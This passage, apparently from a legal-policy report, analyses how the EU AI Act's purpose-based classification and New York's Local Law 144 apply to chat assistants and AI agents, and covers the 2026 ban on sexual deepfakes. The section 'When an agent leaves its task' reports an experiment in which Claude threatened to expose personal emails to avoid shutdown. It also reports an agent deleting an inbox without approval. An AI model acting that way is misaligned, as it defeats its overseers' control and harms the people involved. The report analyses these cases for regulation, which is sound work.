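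The draft guidelines say that an authority can fine a provider that misclassified its system in order to avoid the high-risk requirements. An honest mistake therefore leads first to an order to correct it, while a fine for the misclassification itself seems to require proof that the provider meant to avoid the requirements. The written assessment helps show intent, because an authority can consider whether anyone could have believed it.

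Authorities have had no chance to show how they will use this power. Article 80 applies from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's online copy (*Article 80*), but the classification rules for the Annex III list don't apply until December 2027.

There is a larger gap for systems that providers say were never on the list, because the duties to document and register don't cover them. If a vendor says its general assistant isn't for hiring, it leaves no record of that judgement, so an authority must start with the vendor's public materials or an outside tip.

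If one company built both the assistant and its underlying model, the European Union's July regulation lets the AI Office demand access and explanations, enter the company's business premises in the EU, copy records and order the company to retain data. The office can act on a complaint or on its own initiative, and it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses. But its exclusive authority covers deployers only if they belong to the same corporate group as the provider. The AI Office could therefore examine the vendor's logs while a national authority examined the employer's hiring files. The two would have to compare findings to learn whether a ban on using the assistant for hiring was real.

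### Local Law 144

New York City lets companies judge for themselves whether its rule on hiring tools covers them. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has prohibited employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

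The law covers a tool only if it is used to "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. The city's rules limit this to three situations:

- The employer relies only on the tool's score, ranking or similar output.
- The employer gives that output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer lets the output overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds, including a person's judgement.

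Suppose two employers license the same CV ranker. One lets the score outweigh everything else, while the other gives it the same weight as work experience. Only the first needs an audit, although the software is identical and an applicant would notice no difference. The employers differ in how their recruiters weigh the score, and the main evidence of that comes from the employers themselves. In the hiring example, the officer invites the top ten without opening the other CVs. She relies only on the ranking, so the law would cover her employer. If the employer said that she had given her own reading equal weight, nobody outside the firm could easily show otherwise.

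Other features of the law make such a claim harder to test. The duties fall on employers and not on vendors, who know which employers bought their software. No one collects the audits centrally, and there is no formal procedure for challenging an employer's view that the law doesn't apply.

### What 155 students found

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) tested the law from a job seeker's position. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 audit reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time.

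The 95% of employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer might use no such tool, never have heard of the law, or have decided that its tool fell outside it. It might also be waiting for an auditor or hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one. The researchers could count the employers that had complied, but they couldn't determine how many were required to.

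The employers' own explanations point towards the scope rule. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Nobody could verify the 23 answers, and employers that knew they were breaking the law had little reason to reply.

Some employers published statements that they did not rely solely on automated tools. They had plainly misread the rule, which also covers employers that merely give the tool the most weight. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool wasn't covered.

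The study's limits probably make the law look a little worse than it was. An employer may send the notice to candidates after they apply, and the students never applied. The sample also came largely from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

The published audits may overrepresent tools with good results. An audit compares how often a tool favours each group. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the women's impact ratio is 0.75. US practice treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

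The law gives employers a reason to behave this way. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a terrible result and still comply, but a rejected applicant could use that result in a discrimination lawsuit. A lawyer might well advise a client that it is safer to stay outside the law's scope, or even to risk the daily fine. The researchers could not prove that this had happened, but their results are what one would expect if it had.

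Even an employer that accepts that the law covers it has considerable freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law lets the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### The Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller published the audit in December 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

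The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, mostly waited for complaints and received very few. To find out why, the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells bias audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's.

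The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, with issues such as the auditor's independence, the data used and how the company posted its results.

Those 32 companies were on the department's list because researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already found their audits online. Both reviews therefore checked companies that had accepted that the law covered them. Neither could detect employers that had wrongly decided the law did not cover them, the group the 2024 study suggests examining. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the department did not consistently ask the city's technology office for help deciding whether a tool was covered, although it had admitted its own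 expertise was limited.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly and to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. A demonstration would show what a tool can do, but only an interview or an internal record could show how much weight a recruiter gives it. The department refused to investigate why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It said its resources were limited and it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is a poor argument because the department's hotline lost most of the test complaints.

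It is also unclear whether the department may investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues understood the law as giving it no such power, whereas the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement.

The department has since become more assertive. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has brought an enforcement-minded approach from the Federal Trade Commission. This change in general conduct doesn't establish that anyone is now testing employers' claims to be outside Local Law 144. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) separately orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

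New York's experience suggests two fixes. One is to make an employer that uses such a tool record why it thinks the law doesn't apply, much as Article 6(4) requires of providers. The other is to shift the burden of proof, as Colorado's draft presumption about recruiters would. Connecticut has addressed the incentive to hide results with a law, effective in October 2027, that lets courts hearing a discrimination claim consider evidence that the employer tested its tool for bias. That would give employers a reason to test and to keep the results, though they would still be the first to judge whether the tool was a substantial factor in their decisions.

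### Sorting conversations by purpose

An AI company processes the requests, so it has evidence that New York's officials lacked. Having people read millions of conversations would be impractical and intrusive, so companies use a model to sort them.

Anthropic described its Clio system in a 2024 paper by Tamkin, McCain, Handa and colleagues. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out details that could identify anyone. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups with too few people. Anthropic's analysts can see, for example, that many users asked for help with job applications, but they can't see who those users were or what they wrote.

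To measure Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations in several languages, whose topics they already knew. Clio recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy. Real conversations are messier, so this is probably close to a best case.

For *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, OpenAI used automated classifiers to sort messages by topic and by whether they were for work. The classifiers put about 5.7% of messages under health, fitness, beauty or self-care. In January 2026 OpenAI said that more than 5% of all messages were about health care. The researchers compared the classifiers with human judgements on public conversations. The classifiers agreed with the human judges much better on whether a message was for work than on its topic, and the judges often disagreed with each other about topic.

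These figures are a poor guide to regulated uses. A parent asking about a rash, a student revising for an exam and a doctor choosing a dose all ask about health, but only the doctor is treating a patient. The paper also covered only consumer accounts, whereas a personnel department would be most likely to rank applicants through a business account. Neither paper measured how often employers rank applicants with a chat assistant.

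Classifier errors matter more when a vendor is looking for one rare use. Suppose one conversation in a thousand involves ranking job applicants, and a classifier catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 9,990, so fewer than one flag in eleven would be correct. The vendor could adjust for these errors when estimating how many such conversations occur, but it could not treat a single flag as proof against a customer.

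Estimates of this kind could still give a regulator the evidence of actual use it needs to question a vendor's exclusion of hiring under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines. But a vendor that never sorts its conversations has none to hand over, so vendors may be tempted not to check. Wright and colleagues worried about the same temptation in New York, where an employer that doesn't test its software has no bad result to explain. A rule that treats knowledge as evidence of purpose should therefore also require companies to check how their systems are used.

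### Vetted access

A company can ask about purpose before it grants access to some functions. These are usually dual-use, meaning the same ability serves protective and harmful ends. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who use them to break in.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a programme that would give vetted life science institutions a less restricted version of the model. Anthropic had made a similar arrangement that May for customers whose legitimate biology work its safety filters would otherwise block. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which let individuals verify their identity and companies request access for a whole team, so that the model would interfere less with legitimate security work. Malware and unauthorised attacks remained forbidden.

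Vetting establishes who someone is and where they work, but not why they made a particular request. A verified researcher can turn to crime or have their password stolen by a criminal. Vetting does provide a named person to hold responsible and a promise to hold them to. This makes it stronger than a bare declaration, like those Chinese platforms collect from people who post AI-generated content.

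Checking credentials works best where there are few legitimate users and their employers have something to lose. Nearly every business hires, so a vendor of hiring tools could hardly refuse one for lack of credentials. But the vendor could switch off candidate ranking by default and unlock it only for customers that sign up as employers and accept the duties of a deployer. Both sides would then have a dated record of the customer's stated purpose. An employer could get around this by asking for summaries and ranking the candidates itself, but then a person would at least be doing the ranking.

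### Where the evidence runs out

When someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, the developer receives no requests to sort. The July amendment to the AI Act accounts for this loss of control in its ban on non-consensual sexual images, which has applied since 2 December 2026. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a provider that keeps control of its system, for instance by offering it through a website, may be expected to track misuse. What the provider must do to correct misuse depends partly on how it released the system, including whether the system is open source.

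A similar gap exists for some of the largest customers. Businesses can negotiate terms under which the vendor doesn't keep their requests, and Anthropic excludes organisations with such agreements from Clio's analysis. Banks, hospitals and big employers have good reasons to want these terms, and they make many of the decisions that purpose-based rules cover. The AI Office can order a company to retain data for an investigation, but it can't recover what the company has already deleted, so the customer's own records may be the only ones.

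People can also lie about their purpose. A user who wants an assistant to rank real candidates, which the vendor's policy forbids, can describe them as characters in a novel. The officer could also ask about applicants one at a time, so that each question looks like an innocent request for a summary, and then compare them in her own notes.

The hardest cases to check involve no deceit. Suppose a manager uploads the profiles of twelve employees and asks who has the strongest record in sales. She may be choosing a conference speaker or deciding whom to dismiss. The request, the files and the answer are the same in both cases, and the purpose depends on what she does afterwards. An investigator couldn't determine it from a complete log of the conversation, even with a better classifier, and would have to find out what happened to the employees.

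### The privacy objection

To check what people use an assistant for, a person or program has to read what they typed. People tell chat assistants about illnesses, debts and affairs. The employer's conversation contains the CVs of 200 applicants, who never agreed to let a software company examine them. If users expect surveillance, some will stop asking questions that would have helped them, and those with bad intentions will move to a downloaded model.

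The AI Act does not remove this concern. Under Article 2(7), as amended, EU law on data protection and confidential communications applies to personal data processed under the Act. The preamble suggests that providers track misuse, but only in full compliance with privacy law.

Defenders of usage analysis can reply that systems like Clio show staff only large groups of conversations, with no names. This answers only part of the objection, because a model still processes each conversation before grouping it, and a company that can sort conversations by medical purpose could sort them by political opinion if a government insisted. Anthropic also runs Clio for safety investigations, whose results only authorised staff can see, so the same technique is used both for anonymous research and to search for misuse.

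The evidence for a stated purpose should match what is being checked. Rough usage totals across thousands of customers are enough to raise the question of whether a vendor's ban on hiring uses is real. To find out whether one employer ranked its applicants with an assistant, an authority can examine that firm's shortlists, emails and rejection letters, or interview its recruiters, without reading anyone else's conversations. Officials investigated discrimination this way before chat assistants existed.

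The check works less well if the personnel officer used her own account on her own phone. The vendor would class her as a consumer, the employer might not know she had used the system, and the shortlist would look as if she had written it herself.

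## Do AI agents blur purpose?

A manager who asks a chat assistant which employee has the best sales record still has to act on the answer herself. An AI agent can take that step for her, with tools such as a mailbox, a web browser or a personnel database. The complaint that agents blur purpose can mean any of four things:

- The user sets the goal at run time, long after the vendor has written its documents.
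- The agent picks sub-tasks that nobody named.
- Several agents or tools together serve a use that none of them serves alone.
- The agent acts outside any purpose that anyone gave it.

The user's choice of goal is the least serious of these problems, because it also arises with ordinary chat assistants and the Commission's draft guidelines already deal with it.

### What the Commission has said about agents

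The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help desk's website, explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model. The agent is also an AI system, since it usually has an interface. The AI Act's rules for models and for systems therefore both apply, even though the Act never mentions agents.

The Commission says the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities may require safeguards in an agent's design. It adds that the transparency duties in Article 50 apply if the agent deals with people or generates content, and that the high-risk requirements will apply if its purpose is on the list. The underlying model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission considers whether to designate the model as posing systemic risk. Autonomy can therefore move a model into the stricter tier,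 but the classification of a system built on it still depends on the system's purpose.

This establishes that agents have no special exemption, but it doesn't explain how to identify the purpose of a system that writes its own plan. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and may develop further strategies if it sees a need.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), a group of compliance specialists, interpret the definitions similarly in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. They argue that an agent's class depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect, not on its technical design. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that summarises meeting notes has only transparency duties, though both may be the same language model connected to a few tools.

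### "Fill this vacancy"

Suppose the employer in the hiring example has bought a general office agent instead of a chat assistant. The agent can search the web and use the company's mailbox, calendar and files. A manager types "fill this vacancy", adds one line about the job and goes to a meeting. The agent writes an advertisement, looks for candidates, collects 200 applications, ranks them, books ten interviews and rejects everyone else.

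The manager's request is easier to classify than the personnel officer's, even though she never asked for a ranking. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, recruitment starts when an employer begins to identify and attract potential applicants and ends when the parties conclude a contract, so a listed use has begun before anyone applies. The table shows how the draft would treat each of the agent's steps if a separate tool performed it.

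| What the agent does | Would a tool for this step alone be high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Works out the necessary qualifications and writes the advertisement | Yes, since the qualifications affect who can succeed |
| Places the advertisement on a trade website | No, because every visitor to the site can see it |
| Picks out people on social media and shows them the advertisement | Yes, if it profiles them or affects who learns of the job |
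| Searches professional networks and draws up a list of candidates | Yes |
| Confirms receipt of each application | No, a procedural task |
| Checks a lawyer's bar membership in the official register | No, if it reports only "confirmed" or "not confirmed" |
| Ranks the applicants | Yes |
| Books the interviews | No, a procedural task |
| Rejects the other applicants | Yes, if the agent chooses whom to reject |

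The agent moves in and out of high-risk work several times in an afternoon, but the answers to the other two questions stay the same. The manager intended recruitment, however she imagined the agent would do it. Under paragraph 12 of the draft, the vendor is the provider if it sold the agent for any office task and excluded nothing. If the vendor clearly excluded hiring in all its materials, the employer takes over the provider's duties under Article 25.

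In practice, the agent differs from the chat assistant in speed. The officer using the chat assistant had to send the invitations herself, but the agent may have sent 190 rejections by the time the manager comes back. A provider must complete the conformity assessment before anyone uses the system. Nannini and colleagues point out that reviewing an agent's actions afterwards cannot undo an email to an outsider. Where such an action leaves too much risk, they argue, the agent must ask for confirmation first. That would help the applicants, but the agent would still be high-risk because human review doesn't change a system's purpose.

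### Steps that nobody asked for

The vacancy example is simple because the goal itself is on the list. Cases are harder when the goal is not on the list but one of the agent's steps is, as in Schnurr's example of an assistant that drifts into high-risk work while pursuing a broader goal.

A dispatcher at a delivery firm might tell an agent to "get tomorrow's parcels out on time", leaving it to decide which driver gets which round. According to the European Commission's draft, this is not a use listed in Annex III if the agent goes by neutral facts, such as who is available and who lives near the depot. If it favours drivers with good ratings or quick replies, however, it is allocating tasks on the basis of personal behaviour, which Annex III covers. Whether a listed use has begun therefore depends on a criterion that the software picked and that nobody may ever look at, since the dispatcher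 sees a rota either way.

Suppose also that the vendor has excluded the management of workers in every document. The agent is then not high-risk under paragraph 12. Article 25 passes the provider's duties to someone who modifies the system's intended purpose, but it is hard to argue that the dispatcher did so by asking for parcels to arrive on time. On the plain reading, nobody owes the drivers any of the high-risk duties, even though their rota comes from a system doing listed work.

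One answer is to attribute the agent's choice to the firm that uses it. EU data protection law does roughly this. Nannini and colleagues report that the Spanish data protection authority said in February 2026 guidance that an agent's autonomy does not remove legal responsibility. The processing remains attributable to the controller, the organisation that deploys the agent and determines the purposes and essential means. This works in data protection because a controller has duties for everything it does with personal data. Under the AI Act, the same approach would make the delivery firm the provider of a high-risk system, with duties it had no reason to expect.

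The case for holding the vendor responsible is stronger here than with the chat assistant. A personnel officer who ranks applicants in breach of the vendor's terms is a customer ignoring the exclusion, whereas an agent that starts rating drivers unprompted is the vendor's own product exceeding its documented limits. Paragraph 12 doesn't cover this because it compares a vendor's exclusions with its marketing, not with what the product does.

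Nannini and colleagues suggest that a company that lets customers use its agent platform for anything should either restrict the platform's purpose "contractually and technically" or design it for the strictest category of use the company can foresee. Technical restriction goes beyond what paragraph 12 contains. Their example is an agent that summarises email, which needs permission to read the inbox but not to send or delete anything. A model may not follow an instruction not to delete files, but it cannot delete them through a connection that has no delete function. In the delivery firm, the equivalent would be to deny the agent access to the drivers' ratings.

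This has limits. The firm may need the ratings for another task it has given the agent, such as answering customers' complaints, and a recruiting agent needs the CVs. The suggestion to design for the strictest foreseeable category also goes beyond the Commission's draft, published a month after the paper. Under that draft, foreseeable misuse does not by itself change a system's class.

### Several agents with one purpose

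Businesses often divide work between agents. Hacker and Holweg (2026) explain in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that small agents cost less to build and test, and that companies can reuse them in other settings. A coordinating program, usually called an orchestrator, splits a request into sub-tasks and assigns each one to a suitable agent. It passes files between the agents and may pause for a person's approval. To fill the vacancy, one agent might search for candidates, another might extract skills from CVs and a third might book interviews.

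Some of these modules would qualify for an exemption from the high-risk class if assessed separately. Providers cannot exploit this under paragraph 75 of the European Commission's draft, which treats modules as one system if together they materially influence a decision about an individual. The same applies to agents that work through linked actions, if those actions together serve "an intended high-risk purpose".

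Paragraph 76 lets a procedural or preparatory part keep its exemption if it is separable and its output isn't used in the decision. The agent that extracts skills from CVs provides input for the ranking, so it counts as part of the high-risk system, while an agent that only confirms receipt of applications does not.

The interview scheduler influences hiring decisions only if the ranking agent uses information from it. If the scheduler just receives ten names from the ranking agent and finds a time for each, it doesn't affect who is chosen. If it also reports that a candidate took four days to reply, and the ranking agent moves that candidate down, the scheduler has begun to influence the decision, even if its vendor hasn't changed its code.

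Paragraph 90 makes the position less clear. It withholds the exemption from a module in a system that materially influences a decision, which matches paragraph 75. But it also withholds the exemption from a module that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read literally, even the program that confirms receipt would lose its exemption just because it runs alongside agents, and paragraph 76 would protect very little. Paragraph 90 also cites paragraph 72, which distinguishes people from companies, when it presumably means paragraph 75. Both look like drafting errors. Unless the Commission corrects the wording in the final version, vendors of simple components will have a reason to keep them out of agent products.

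The draft also doesn't specify who the provider of a combination is. If one vendor sells the whole set, that vendor is the provider. If an employer buys three agents from three vendors and links them to fill vacancies, the employer has built the combined system and put it to use, so it looks like the provider. The vendors could hardly have assessed a combination they never saw. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that the companies developing the underlying models cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only with a particular set of tools in a particular workplace. Some risk management therefore has to continue after deployment. Gardhouse and colleagues think the duty of cooperation in the amended Article 25(2) deals with part of the problem.

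Osmond and Jego (2026) go further in *Mind the Gap*, arguing that the Act has no clear way to assign responsibility for combinations. They describe a company that downloads an open model, puts it in a program that lets it act repeatedly, and gives it access to a live database. But they treat the model's creator as the provider. Under the Act, the model and the system each have a provider, so the company in their example would be the provider of the system it built.

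An orchestrator that finds and uses other companies' agents at run time is a harder case, because nobody configured that combination in advance. The manager's request to fill a vacancy may supply the high-risk purpose that paragraph 75 requires, whereas the dispatcher's request to deliver parcels doesn't. Paragraph 75 stops a provider from splitting up a high-risk system to escape the rules, but it does little about a high-risk combination that nobody intended.

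### When an agent leaves its task

An agent can also pursue its original goal by means its users would not accept. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, and access to a simulated company's emails. Claude learned from the emails that the company's leaders planned to shut it down. It threatened to disclose personal information it had found in the emails unless they cancelled the plan. A purpose test does not help here, because the system's purpose was the same before and after the threat.

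Agents have also overstepped their instructions outside the laboratory. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) mentions a security researcher at Meta who reported that an agent had begun deleting her inbox despite instructions to wait for approval.

Suppose an agent went further and broke into a government data portal while working on a customer's research task. No vendor would advertise that use, and Annex III doesn't list it. If nobody had told the agent to enter the portal, the user's request would not help to classify it either. An agent sold for an ordinary purpose such as research would have been outside the high-risk class both before and after the breach.

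The Act's concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse doesn't fill the gap. It covers use outside the intended purpose that results from human behaviour or interaction with other systems. That fits an agent misdirected by a malicious web page, but it fits badly when an agent departs from its task without such influence, since nobody is then using it for anything else. In any case, the provider has to manage foreseeable misuse only if its system is high-risk on other grounds.

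The Act's rules on models are more useful here because they don't depend on what the agent was for. Under the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the provider of a model with systemic risk must always assess four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must test the model as part of an agent that uses tools over several steps, not just with single questions. The Act also requires these providers to report serious incidents. This duty suits a break-in better than a purpose test does, since it starts when something goes wrong and the authorities need to hear of a break-in quickly.

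Other departures are gradual. Nannini and colleagues separate three ways in which an agent's behaviour can change after its sale. Choosing among tools that the provider documented and tested doesn't count as a modification, because the provider foresaw it. An agent that keeps retraining its model on what users do may need a new assessment. The hardest case for them is an agent that accumulates memories between sessions, or combines its tools in ways nobody anticipated, until it is doing work outside its documented uses.

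A recruitment agent might keep notes on which candidates each manager invited. After fifty vacancies, its rankings would reflect one manager's tastes, and perhaps her prejudices. Osmond and Jego would object to calling this learning, because the model inside a typical agent is fixed and the software only feeds stored text back into it. On their view, a rule requiring a new assessment would respond to a change that hasn't occurred. They are right that the model hasn't changed, but the system has changed in every way that matters to an applicant who would have ranked fifth in January and ranks fortieth in June. The size of the effect depends on what the agent stores and how often it consults its notes, which an inspector could find out only if the vendor kept records of both.

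For that reason, Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers save dated snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and operating rules, and compare its behaviour with what they originally assessed. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace its drift. For recruitment agents, this will matter from December 2027, when the postponed rules apply.

The legal test for a "substantial modification" presupposes a conformity assessment, because it covers changes that the provider did not foresee in its initial one. An agent released as an ordinary office tool never had such an assessment. If it drifts into rating staff, an authority has no original assessment to compare it with and has to rely on the vendor's documents and the customer's logs.

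### Whether the Act can cope

The scholars disagree less about the trigger than their conclusions suggest. Osmond and Jego attack it most directly, calling the Act's reliance on a static intended purpose its "foundational flaw" because an agent works out its steps as it goes and its developer can't foresee them.

Yet the same paper criticises the UK's data protection regulator for warning that an agent's purposes might be too wide. It argues that the system prompt and the tools the developer grants strictly limit an agent's purpose. If so, a provider could state that purpose in advance, and the Act's approach would work rather well. The truth is probably in between, because permissions limit what an agent can do but don't determine what it is for. An agent with a mailbox, a calendar and a web browser could organise an office party or hire an accountant. The paper's practical advice, that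 regulators should examine an agent's permissions and its isolation from other systems, is sound even if its account of purpose is inconsistent.

Gardhouse and colleagues also find the Act ill-suited to agents and want policymakers to change course soon. They argue that the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it reaches the market, that its risks stay fairly stable and that everyone involved has a distinct role. But much of their case concerns the duties that follow classification. For example, Article 15 requires accuracy, which presupposes a correct answer. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and no single allocation is correct. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to an ordinary tool that ranks CVs, since there is no correct top ten either. They are content with paragraph 12 on classification.

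Nannini and colleagues have the most confidence in the existing categories but some of the most serious doubts about compliance. Their main theoretical worry is that EU product law treats a modification as an event, such as a software update, while an agent may change continuously. They advise providers to start by listing everything the agent can do, the data and systems it touches, and the people it affects. For a general office agent, that list would be long, but a vendor could write it before the sale, when it couldn't yet list its customers' goals.

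Hacker and Holweg would keep agents within the category of AI systems but attach distinct duties to them. They want oversight to focus on the orchestrator, where agents exchange instructions and new risks arise. This would suit the delivery firm, because the orchestrator is where the instruction "get the parcels out" becomes a decision about which driver to favour. For contract law, they propose a "traffic light" scheme, in which the authorisation an agent needs depends on the risk of the task. They also propose a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent.

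The traffic-light system, devised for contracts, could also work for hiring. An agent might book interviews freely, rank applicants only under supervision and never send a rejection without a person's approval. Such a rule would apply to each action, so nobody would have to decide what the whole agent was for.

All four papers are based on legal texts and technical descriptions. The high-risk rules do not yet apply, so there was no enforcement to study, and the papers' predictions about how authorities will treat agents are untested.

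An experiment by Bisconti and colleagues is relevant to the narrower question of who should have the duties. A simulated office worker asks an agent for a series of harmless file changes and then for a dangerous one, such as weakening an approval rule. The researchers check the files afterwards instead of relying on the agent's report. Across nine models, the agents made the unsafe change in a little under half of the cases.

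Although the user asked for each of those changes, there is good reason to give the main duties to the assistant's provider. The paper describes an agentic system as a model, an environment and a "harness", the software that determines which tools the model can use, what it remembers and which actions go through. If the harness doesn't let the model write to a file, the model can't damage that file, however it responds to the request. The assistant's provider usually builds the harness, and neither the model's developer nor a manager typing requests has the same control over it.

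Hiring could go wrong in the same gradual way. A manager might ask an agent to put all the CVs in one folder, then add a column for years of experience, then remove everyone with fewer than five. She never mentions ranking or selection, but the agent has filtered the applicants. A harness could pause before the deletion and ask whether these are job applications, which a clause in the vendor's terms can't do.

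The experiment is less useful for measuring how often this happens, because the office was artificial and the panel included small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. The case for holding the provider responsible also weakens as customers take over its work. An employer that connects its own applicant database and switches off the confirmation prompts has designed part of the harness and should be responsible for that part.

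## Can one rule combine purpose and capability?

One rule can have both a purpose-based trigger and a capability-based one, as a ban in the EU's AI Act does. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if its system is meant to make such material, or if the system can readily make it and lacks adequate safeguards.

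### How the ban came about

"Nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary portrait into a realistic nude, had been spreading for years before members of the European Parliament began to press for a ban. Köver (2026) reports in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, brought the issue the most public attention. Early in 2026, Grok's users generated countless sexual deepfakes of people who had not consented, including children. Grok is a general-purpose chatbot, so a ban on apps intended for undressing people would probably not have covered it.

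Lawmakers added the ban to the AI Act in a July 2026 amendment. The Parliament voted 423 to 57 in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*), and the Council approved the text on 29 June (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*). The ban began to apply less than a year after the Grok scandal, whereas the recruitment rules the Commission proposed in 2021 are still a year away.

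### Which images count

Article 5(1)(ba) covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person in sexually explicit activity. The person must have explicitly consented to "that generation or manipulation", so consent to a nude photograph does not count as consent to an AI-altered version of it.

Under Recital 12, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, realism depends on the person's face, voice or body, not the setting. A lifelike nude of a politician on the moon would count as realistic, but a cartoon would not. The ban also excludes edits that expose no more of the person than the original, such as a new background or brighter colours.

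Article 5(1)(bb) deals with child sexual abuse material and has no exception for consent. INHOPE, an international network of reporting hotlines, notes in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that generative tools can also produce realistic sexual images of children who do not exist. The recitals include wholly synthetic material in the ban. National law may allow a defence for police investigations and compliance testing. Testers need that defence because they have to try to get past a filter to find out whether it works.

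### When a provider breaks the ban

A provider breaks the ban if its system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material, whatever safeguards the system has. The recital allows for a service that makes sexual images of consenting adults, but the service should collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. Köver describes a typical nudification app that asks only for the user's email address. A checkbox where the user confirms that a stranger in a photograph has consented would hardly be better, because the stranger never sees it.

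Under Article 5(1a), as the European Union adopted it, a provider with a different purpose also breaks the ban if three conditions are all met:

- The system's design, training, capabilities or functions make the prohibited material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
- Users can get that outcome without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the outcome and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

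The word "reproducible" presumably excludes a result that nobody can obtain again. Foreseeable misuse matters more here than in the high-risk rules, because it helps determine whether the safeguards are good enough and so whether the ban applies.

A provider also can't avoid the image ban just by writing careful documents, although it can avoid the high-risk rules that way under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft high-risk guidelines. A prohibition in the terms of service is at most one safeguard among several.

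The recital's examples of the others include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. They must also account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them without significant technical modification.

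The recital's "sufficiently reduce" is a softer standard than the article's "reliably prevent". A provider whose filter stops 99% of attempts could rely on the recital, while an authority could reply that 1% of a million attempts is still 10,000 images. The article prevails if the two conflict, but it requires only "reasonable and adequate" measures, so a court would probably not demand a perfect filter. The standard will also rise with the state of the art, so a filter that is adequate today may not be once competitors have better ones.

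### When a user breaks the ban

A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system "for the purpose of" making the prohibited material, whether or not the system was built for that. The ban covers a photographer who tricks a lawful image generator into undressing a client in a photo, though the generator's provider may have done nothing wrong.

The recital excludes accidental output from the ban. Suppose a clothing company uses an image generator with weak safeguards to show a real model in a new swimsuit, and one of the pictures shows her breasts. The company had a lawful purpose, so it has not broken the ban, although the provider may have. Publishing the picture could still break privacy or criminal law, which the amendment leaves in place.

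Stanciuc's claim that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for the forbidden purpose seems too broad. The test refers only to deployers, so a teenager who uses an app at home to undress a classmate in a photograph would seem to fall outside it and have to be dealt with under other laws, although the app's provider would still be covered. INHOPE reports that in June 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed on stronger criminal rules against child sexual abuse, which address systems "specifically designed or adapted" to produce such material. That wording is closer to a pure purpose test, perhaps because criminal law usually punishes people for what they intended.

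### An app, a generator and a downloadable model

| Question | Undressing app | General image generator with filters | Downloadable model |
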